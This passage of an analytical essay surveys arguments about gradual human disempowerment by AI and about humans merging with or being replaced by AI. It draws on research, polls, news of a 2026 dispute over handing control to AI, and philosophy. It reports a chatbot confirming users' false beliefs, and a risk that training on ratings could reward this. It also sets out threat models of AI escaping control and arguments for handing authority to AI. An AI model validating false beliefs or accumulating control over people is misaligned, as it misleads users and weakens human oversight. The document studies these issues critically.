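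A lineage that arises within its host can also become useful to it. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, under the right conditions, help found new groups, rather like reproductive cells. Whether a lineage becomes a partner or a parasite therefore depends less on where it came from than on whether it does better when its host does. A tumour that has already spread to a second dog loses little when the first dog dies, and an AI that could run without people would lose little if people did badly.

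### Institutions that no longer need people

AI could also weaken people's control without reproducing or becoming part of a larger individual. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence their institutions in two ways. One is through deliberate choices, such as how to vote or what to buy. The other is through being needed, because until now an economy without workers, or a state without officials and soldiers, would have collapsed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

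| | How people steer it deliberately | Why it needs them | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy | They do the work and spend the wages | Most work, and many decisions about spending |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them | Creating ideas and passing them on |
| State | Votes, protests, public consultations | They pay taxes and staff offices, courts and armies | Most of the tax base, administration and policing |

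In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies mostly sell to people who earn money by working. If AI does the work, those people lose their wages and companies have less reason to make what people want. Competition pushes companies to use AI whatever their managers prefer, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. And if students stop training for a job because they expect AI to take it, employers will soon have little choice but to use AI.

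Harmful ideas in a culture have so far had a natural limit, because a movement that told its followers to starve themselves would run out of followers. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas, a movement hostile to humans might outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a cultural pattern that spreads easily between AI models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted its conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and even models from other companies adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

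Governments that rely on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it wouldn't have to worry that they might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Using one institution to fix problems in another can backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

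Rainey's comparison with mitochondria may even be too optimistic. Mitochondria are subordinate to the cell, but the cell needs them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that doesn't need people.

### Who would lose power?

"Disempowerment" can mean very different things. A comment on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* complains that the word covers both people who live well but receive under 1 per cent of the world's income and people who are poor and oppressed.

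Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew 200-fold and people's share fell to 1 per cent, they would still have about twice as much as they have now. However, AI would compete with them for land and energy, so people might be able to afford endless entertainment but not a house.

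People can also lose their wages and still own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, argues that if AIs earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, companies could keep making more AIs until wages barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A small group of owners and officials would then have enormous power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost power.

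The essay also asks why leaders with honest, superintelligent advisers would compete so recklessly that they lost control themselves. Its guess is that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. Even owners would need a way to keep their share of a rapidly changing economy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could create a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI were perfectly aligned with them. If each company's AI correctly warned that the company would fail unless it cut human oversight, all of them might cut it.

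The essay also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI to help them. It adds that the problem is most distinctive if AI is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to prevent people from gradually losing influence. That middle level of alignment may not last, since millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. Both points are plausible, but the first assumes that people will still have the power to act once they see what is happening.

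*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people can stay in control through politics, because they will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, suggest that voting gives people less power when the government doesn't need their money or cooperation.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas in the past people have also resisted technologies and changed how societies used them. People also react to what they expect to happen. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expected AI to displace them might turn against it long before it could do so. Jedlička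 calls this a "social singularity." It might well prevent a gradual loss of control, but partly by causing the open conflict that advocates of merging hope to avoid.

### Handing judgement to Claude

It will take years to find out whether states and economies stop needing people, but researchers can already measure how individuals hand over their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate and summarise the conversations. They looked for three kinds of risk:

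- Distorted beliefs: the AI confirms or encourages a false picture of reality. In some conversations it agreed that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against the user.
- Distorted value judgements: the user lets the AI decide what is right, for example whether to call someone "toxic."
- Distorted actions: the user leaves personal decisions to the AI. Some people had it write all their romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

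| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |

Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer than severe risks to beliefs, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

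The true rate of harm could be higher. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted, because "it wasn't me," but others may have felt the same and never mentioned it. But a risk doesn't always lead to harm, and Sharma and colleagues don't count every kind of dependence as disempowering. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS can still go where they want.

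Two findings are more worrying than the rates. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were giving ratings. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could reward an AI for taking over people's judgement.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest how this could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with unaided people before AI does so on its own. If those teams do better but act on values their human members don't really hold, important work will gradually stop reflecting what people want, even though a person approves every piece of it. Someone who had merged with an AI could have the same problem.

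### Experiments with wrong answers

Conversation records don't usually show whether an AI's advice was correct, so psychologists have run experiments in which they control whether it is. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult an AI that sometimes gave a wrong answer.

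PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46 per cent of questions correctly without help, 71 per cent with a correct AI and about 31 per cent with a faulty one. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Faulty advice lowered accuracy even when people had a reason to try harder. Shaw and Nave call this reliance on AI "cognitive surrender" and found more of it among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on reasoning.

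AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could answer "I don't know," but those with access to an AI that was usually wrong almost stopped doing so. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right, and were about two and a half times as confident. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, so they could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to.

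In real life, people use the same assistant repeatedly and might learn when to distrust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having people discuss five questions with an AI. Each AI was either always right or always wrong, and only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Persuaded by the helpful AI | Persuaded by the AI that was always wrong |
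|---|---|---|
| Participants who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants who didn't | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust the bad adviser only if they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, the helpful AI had no advantage. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to test an assistant before trusting it as part of their own mind, because feedback on a career, an investment or a law may come years later or not at all. In a further experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent.

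These experiments probably exaggerate how often people make mistakes in daily life. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard and instructed some of the AIs to argue for wrong answers, which ordinary assistants don't do on purpose.

Following an AI can also be sensible. On Shaw and Nave's figures, people who can consult an AI that is correct in a share *r* of cases will answer 31 + 40*r* per cent of questions correctly. That is more than the 46 per cent they manage without help if *r* is above about 0.38, and good AI systems do much better than that on most questions. People who use them may therefore be right more often, but they will also be less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. A society could therefore benefit greatly from accurate AI and still have fewer people who would catch its mistakes.

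### The dispute of November 2026

Some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it, according to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 25 November. Supporters of this view argue that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive less. Likewise, they argue, if AI proves better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to hand over control.

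Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want to turn some life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

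Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman, who had already called a handover a terrible idea, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people concerned with AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

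Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He said he opposes an AI that governs society, and distinguished it from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

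Everyone involved had a commercial interest in the debate. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the week before, and its rivals were trying to reassure a public that had become hostile to AI. But the executives disagreed less than the headlines suggest. None of them publicly defended letting AI govern, and all of their companies are building AI that does more and more of people's work.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, but a long series of tasks can add up to governing. A benefits office might let an AI draft its letters, then check claims, then decide the easy cases and finally most of the hard ones. By then the AI would be deciding who gets public money, although nobody had voted to let it govern. Voters could overrule it, but only if enough people in the office could still tell when it was wrong.

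## Would merging divide humanity or replace it?

Merging might end a conflict between humans and machines but start another between people who merged and people who refused. If nearly everyone merged, few people would be left to object, but it might be unclear whether humanity had survived.

### The Artilect War

The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, forecasts a war between people over whether to build godlike machines, which he calls artilects (short for "artificial intellects"). He made the forecast in a 2005 book and later condensed it into a paper with the same title. He expects three camps:

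- Cosmists want to build artilects. Many will treat this as a kind of religion, in which humanity is a stepping stone to a higher form of being.
- Terrans, named after the Earth, want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out.
- Cyborgs, or Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial parts to their brains bit by bit.

De Garis sides with the Cosmists, though he admits to being torn. His argument for war runs roughly as follows:

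1. Artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and rival armies will depend on them, so companies and governments won't stop improving them.
2. Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions of people.
3. Terrans can't wait, because artilects and Cyborgs will soon be too powerful to defeat.
4. Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they will arm themselves.
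5. Therefore Terrans will strike first, Cosmists will strike back, and billions will die.

Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by turning everyone into artilects, a hope similar to Altman's for "one team." De Garis thinks Cyborgs would make the war start sooner, because Terrans would see them as the enemy. He puts the brain's processing rate at about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second and a handheld artilect's at 10<sup>40</sup>. If a Cyborg carried one such device, the brain would do one part in 10<sup>24</sup> of the processing, and a Terran would see an artilect with a trace of human in it. Terrans would also be horrified to watch their children become alien to them. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he expects a sizeable share of humanity to refuse such changes.

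These figures measure raw switching speed, and de Garis accepts that speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. He also expected handheld objects to store a trillion trillion bits by about 2020, which hasn't happened. But Terrans could distrust Cyborgs even if his numbers are wrong, because nobody watching a merged person could easily tell whether the human or the AI was making the decisions.

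### How likely is such a war?

De Garis bases his claim of two evenly matched camps on votes at his own talks, where 40 to 60 per cent of the audience usually favours building artilects. People who attend such talks aren't typical, and he reports that most of them are as ambivalent as he is, so they are unlikely to fight a war of extermination. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a view that fits neither camp.

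The argument for striking first has the same form as Fearon's account of a declining power that fears the peace it will have to accept later. But Terrans and Cosmists would have better ways to avoid fighting than humans and AIs have. They would live in the same countries and often in the same families. They could vote, inspect one another's data centres and agree on limits. A limit on brain implants would be the hardest to enforce, because a person could hide an implant.

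Terrans would also have to win everywhere, since any country they missed could resume the research. In de Garis's scenario, they do this by seizing a world government, which he expects to exist by the middle of the century. Yet he also predicts that the American and Chinese defence departments will be firmly Cosmist. If he is right, Terrans would have a good reason not to start the war, since they would be fighting the two strongest armies in the world.

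The two sides might separate. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) describes a version of the forecast in which Cosmists escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans. Finney compares it with Moravec's suggestion that AIs in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. Separation would give both sides much of what they want, if the Terrans trusted the artilects not to come back.

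De Garis reaches his figure of billions of deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). At best, such a curve shows how deadly another world war would be, not that one will happen. For decades, states have had enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people without using them in that way.

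A war on this scale therefore seems unlikely, though de Garis also predicts assassinations and sabotage, which require far fewer committed people. His point about Cyborgs is stronger than his forecast. Merging wouldn't reassure people who oppose superintelligence because it might escape human control, since they have much the same reason to oppose a superintelligent person.

### Who would get to merge?

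People could also divide without fighting, if only some of them could merge. In The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (July 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds and who would be allowed in. Torres expects technology billionaires to keep everyone else out, since many of these billionaires already live in gated communities and own bunkers.

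That is too confident, because companies usually make more money by selling to billions of people than by turning them away. The need for surgery could limit access more than greed. If a surgical team with a robot could fit ten implants a day, 300 days a year, reaching a billion people in ten years would take more than 33,000 teams. An interface that people could wear or inhale would avoid surgery, if anyone can make one that works well enough.

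Wider access wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Suppose two neighbours earn the same, and regular upgrades raise a merged person's income by 10 per cent a year. If one merges ten years before the other, the first will earn about 2.6 times as much by the time the second merges, and will keep that ratio if both incomes then grow at the same rate. The second could catch up only by starting with the newest version, as people who buy their first phone today do. This assumes that merging gives people an advantage, which the evidence on human-AI teams gives some reason to doubt.

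Ownership of the hardware matters most for uploads. Someone whose implant fails still has a body, but an uploaded person would exist only on a computer, whose owner could raise the rent or switch it off. Truthdig raises the worse possibility that a ruler could torture an uploaded person forever, because software doesn't age. People would need legal protection from the computers' owners as well as access to uploading.

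Those who declined to merge might find themselves at a growing disadvantage. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and three co-authors explain how this can happen without force. Whether a trait is a disability depends partly on how other people organise work and social life. Illiteracy, for example, is no handicap in a society where nobody reads, but it shuts people out of most jobs in one where everyone does. If merged people redesigned work around abilities that only they had, unmerged people would become disabled even though their own abilities had not changed.

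### Would the unmerged keep equal rights?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks equality could be the first thing lost. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and a 2004 essay on transhumanism, he argues that liberal societies give people equal rights because they believe everyone shares a human essence that matters more than even large differences in looks and intelligence. If some people changed that essence in themselves, they might claim greater rights, and everyone else could no longer reply that all people share it.

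Buchanan replies in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that equal moral status depends on passing a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and act on them is a person, and a genius has no stronger right to life than anybody else. Making some people much cleverer would put them further above the threshold without pushing anyone below it. But Buchanan accepts that the enhanced might wrongly believe they had a higher status. Some rights also depend on competence, which is why adults don't let children sign contracts. If merged people could understand risks that nobody else could, they might restrict what others could decide for themselves.

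Buchanan has the better account of why people deserve equal rights, but a good claim to a right doesn't guarantee that others will respect it. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), written by theologians who advise the Vatican, notes that many institutions, including hospitals and schools, arose from needs that people share. If merged people never fell ill and learned without teachers, they would have less reason to pay for hospitals or schools.

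Nick Bostrom doubts that people would fall into two separate groups. In his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, he expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, which would overlap with the range of unenhanced people. People already differ greatly in ability and power, and law and custom mostly keep the strong from killing the weak. A continuum is plausible for implants that improve memory a little, but less so for uploading, because a person either has a living brain or doesn't.

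### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) measured American opinion on brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Fifty-six per cent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent said it would be a good one and 31 per cent weren't sure. For themselves, 78 per cent wouldn't want such a chip and 20 per cent would.

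Opinion depended heavily on what the implant was for:

| Use of a brain implant | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people move | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

A majority, 64 per cent, also supported implants to treat mental decline in old age. So most people objected to using a brain chip to go beyond ordinary abilities, which is what advocates of merging want, rather than to the chip itself.

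Of those surveyed, 57 per cent expected the gap between rich and poor to widen if such chips became widespread, and only 10 per cent expected it to narrow. Sixty per cent thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip. Pew notes that some American states have already banned employers from requiring implants. These laws do not necessarily stop a company from favouring staff with implants for promotion.

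Most people (62 per cent) thought chips would make workers more productive, but only 24 per cent thought the chips would improve decisions.

In Pew's survey of 10,260 adults, 59 per cent said that widespread use of chip implants would be more acceptable to them if people could turn the implants on and off. Vanian (2022), writing in Fortune, reported this as six in ten Americans being willing to consider such an implant, but a person could accept other people's chips and still refuse one. An off switch would also be less useful in a close merger, since someone who kept half their memories in the AI would lose them while it was off.

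Newer polls don't show that opinion has changed much. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a 2024 YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories in which 20 per cent of people, including 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, said they would consider a brain chip. The overall figure matches Pew's 20 per cent, but the questions and populations differ. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* describes a survey of 500 American consumers that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in November 2026. In it, 39 per cent were interested in devices that sense brain activity to help with sleep, focus or mood, and 29 per cent would use devices controlled by thought. The sample is small, and sensing brain activity from outside the head is very different from merging with a machine.

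### Religious objections

In the Pew survey, 81 per cent of highly religious Americans thought using chips to process information better was "meddling with nature" and crossed a line. People with little religious commitment split 50 to 49 per cent.

The Catholic Church's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) holds that body and soul form a single nature. If that is right, copying the information in someone's brain would leave out part of the person. It also describes intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which develops through bodily experience and relationships. This counts against treating the mind as a set of functions that a machine could take over.

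The International Theological Commission welcomes medical progress and accepts that people naturally want to surpass themselves. It objects to transhumanism mainly because, in its view, transhumanists start from resentment of the human condition, especially the body, and end by accepting people only if they become more perfect. The commission also fears a split between a superior humanity with powerful tools and a "primitive" one doomed to extinction. It contrasts the dream of making oneself godlike with divinisation, the Christian belief that people can share in God's life as a gift. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), similarly presents grace as the authentic way to become "more than human."

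Someone who doesn't believe in grace or the soul has no reason to accept the parts of the case that rest on them. But the fear that merging would divide humanity doesn't depend on theology, and a secular reader can also question whether contempt for present human life is a good guide to improving it. The charge of resentment is less fair to someone who loves their life and wants more of it.

Some Christians support transhumanism. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity* responds warmly to the encyclical and adopts its question of what these technologies would do for "the least among us." Someone could ask that question and still support an implant if poor people could have it too.

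### Would digital successors be human?

Suppose that nobody fought and everyone could upload. Torres argues in The Nation that this would still be the end of humanity:

1. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, wouldn't age and could share memories directly.
2. Beings so unlike us would be a new species, which Torres calls "digital posthumans."
3. If everyone became one, or those who didn't died out, no members of *Homo sapiens* would remain.
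4. A species with no members is extinct.
5. Therefore the merger would bring about human extinction, whatever its advocates called it.

Torres makes the same point in Truthdig, arguing that Altman's plan implies that "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct." Torres doesn't object to technology that improves people as human beings, such as pacemakers, cochlear implants and the stone tools of early humans, but does object to technology that replaces them. Some powerful people seem to welcome replacement. According to Torres, Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

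The argument works for uploading but not for most other mergers. People with brain implants remain *Homo sapiens*, and their children are born without implants. Even if every adult had an implant, the species would continue. Gradually replacing people's brains wouldn't end it either, as long as people kept having children in the ordinary way.

"Extinction" also covers very different events. In the book *Human Extinction*, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. An asteroid could cause both, but universal uploading would cause only the first, so it could count as extinction without being as bad as an asteroid strike.

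### Descendants without human bodies

Moravec thought very little need be lost if machines replaced humanity. In *Mind Children*, he regards intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, including those that did not begin as a human brain. They would work for people at first and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while humanity faded away. He argued that people already passed on their achievements mainly through culture rather than genes, and that machines could inherit this culture. They could also remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds worked.

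The comparison with children leaves out how the parents die. A mother who dies of old age after raising a family has not suffered the same fate as one whose children starved her to get the house, even if they kept her letters. It also matters whether the machines would carry on human culture or only store it, since a machine could store every song ever written without caring about music.

Bostrom's defence depends less on ancestry. In the 2005 paper he distinguishes dignity as the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as an excellence or nobility that people have in different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, and perhaps more of the second than we do. He also argues that giving them moral status wouldn't take any from humans, just as ending slavery didn't lower the status of people who were already free. He adds that modern people, with their books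 and medicines, might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks posthuman lives would be degraded or worthless. It doesn't fully answer Torres, who could grant that posthumans would have dignity and still think it terrible if no humans were left. Bostrom's wider work suggests he would disagree. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential, so the end of *Homo sapiens* need not count as a catastrophe if worthy successors continued.

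### What is worth preserving?

Torres and Bostrom could agree on every fact about a future of digital minds and still disagree about whether humanity had a good future, because they value different things. Those values also affect how much consent matters.

| What someone values | Everyone uploads by choice | Someone forces everyone to upload |
|---|---|---|
| The biological species | The species ends, though nobody was forced | The species ends, whatever the uploads are like |
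| Particular persons | Acceptable if people survive uploading and understand the risk | A grave wrong, and mass killing if people don't survive |
| Traits such as consciousness and care | Nothing essential ends if the uploads have them | Nothing essential ends if the uploads have them |

Someone who values the species itself has to say that its voluntary end would be a loss, even if everyone was glad to have uploaded. This view is defensible, since many people would think something valuable was lost if all the speakers of a language freely switched to another, though nobody would have been wronged. But few would keep the language alive by forbidding children to learn any other, and a ban on merging would restrict people's freedom in a similar way. A ban might also be unnecessary, since the species would survive as long as a large enough community didn't merge.

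Someone who values particular persons would mainly ask whether a volunteer would survive the procedure, and the answer depends on the theory of personal identity. On this view, people who refuse matter just as much, so posthumans could live beside them but should not crowd them out. Another danger is that uploads might fuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) cites science fiction in which people respond to powerful technology by combining into fewer minds, and extends the idea until only one mind remains. If eight billion people became one, only one person would be left, even if no one had died.

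The last row of the table shows the weakness of valuing traits alone. If a government uploaded everyone by force and the uploads turned out conscious and kind, every trait on the list would be present. Most people would still think the government had done something monstrous, so a defender of posthuman successors needs to value consent as well. Bostrom does, since he wants individuals to decide which enhancements to use.

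Consent is harder to apply to the next generation than to adults who agree to upload, because a child created as a digital mind can't agree beforehand. This doesn't make creating such a child wrong, since ordinary children don't choose their bodies either. But a population could become entirely digital within a few generations even though only its earliest members chose to.

For humanity to be replaced completely by free choice, billions of people would have to want it, and in Pew's survey most Americans didn't want even a chip. Opinion may change if early volunteers do well. If it doesn't, anyone who forecasts that posthumans will entirely replace humans has to explain what happens to the people who refuse. If those people lose their land or their lives, someone who values consciousness and care also has reason to object, because the people who refused were conscious and caring.
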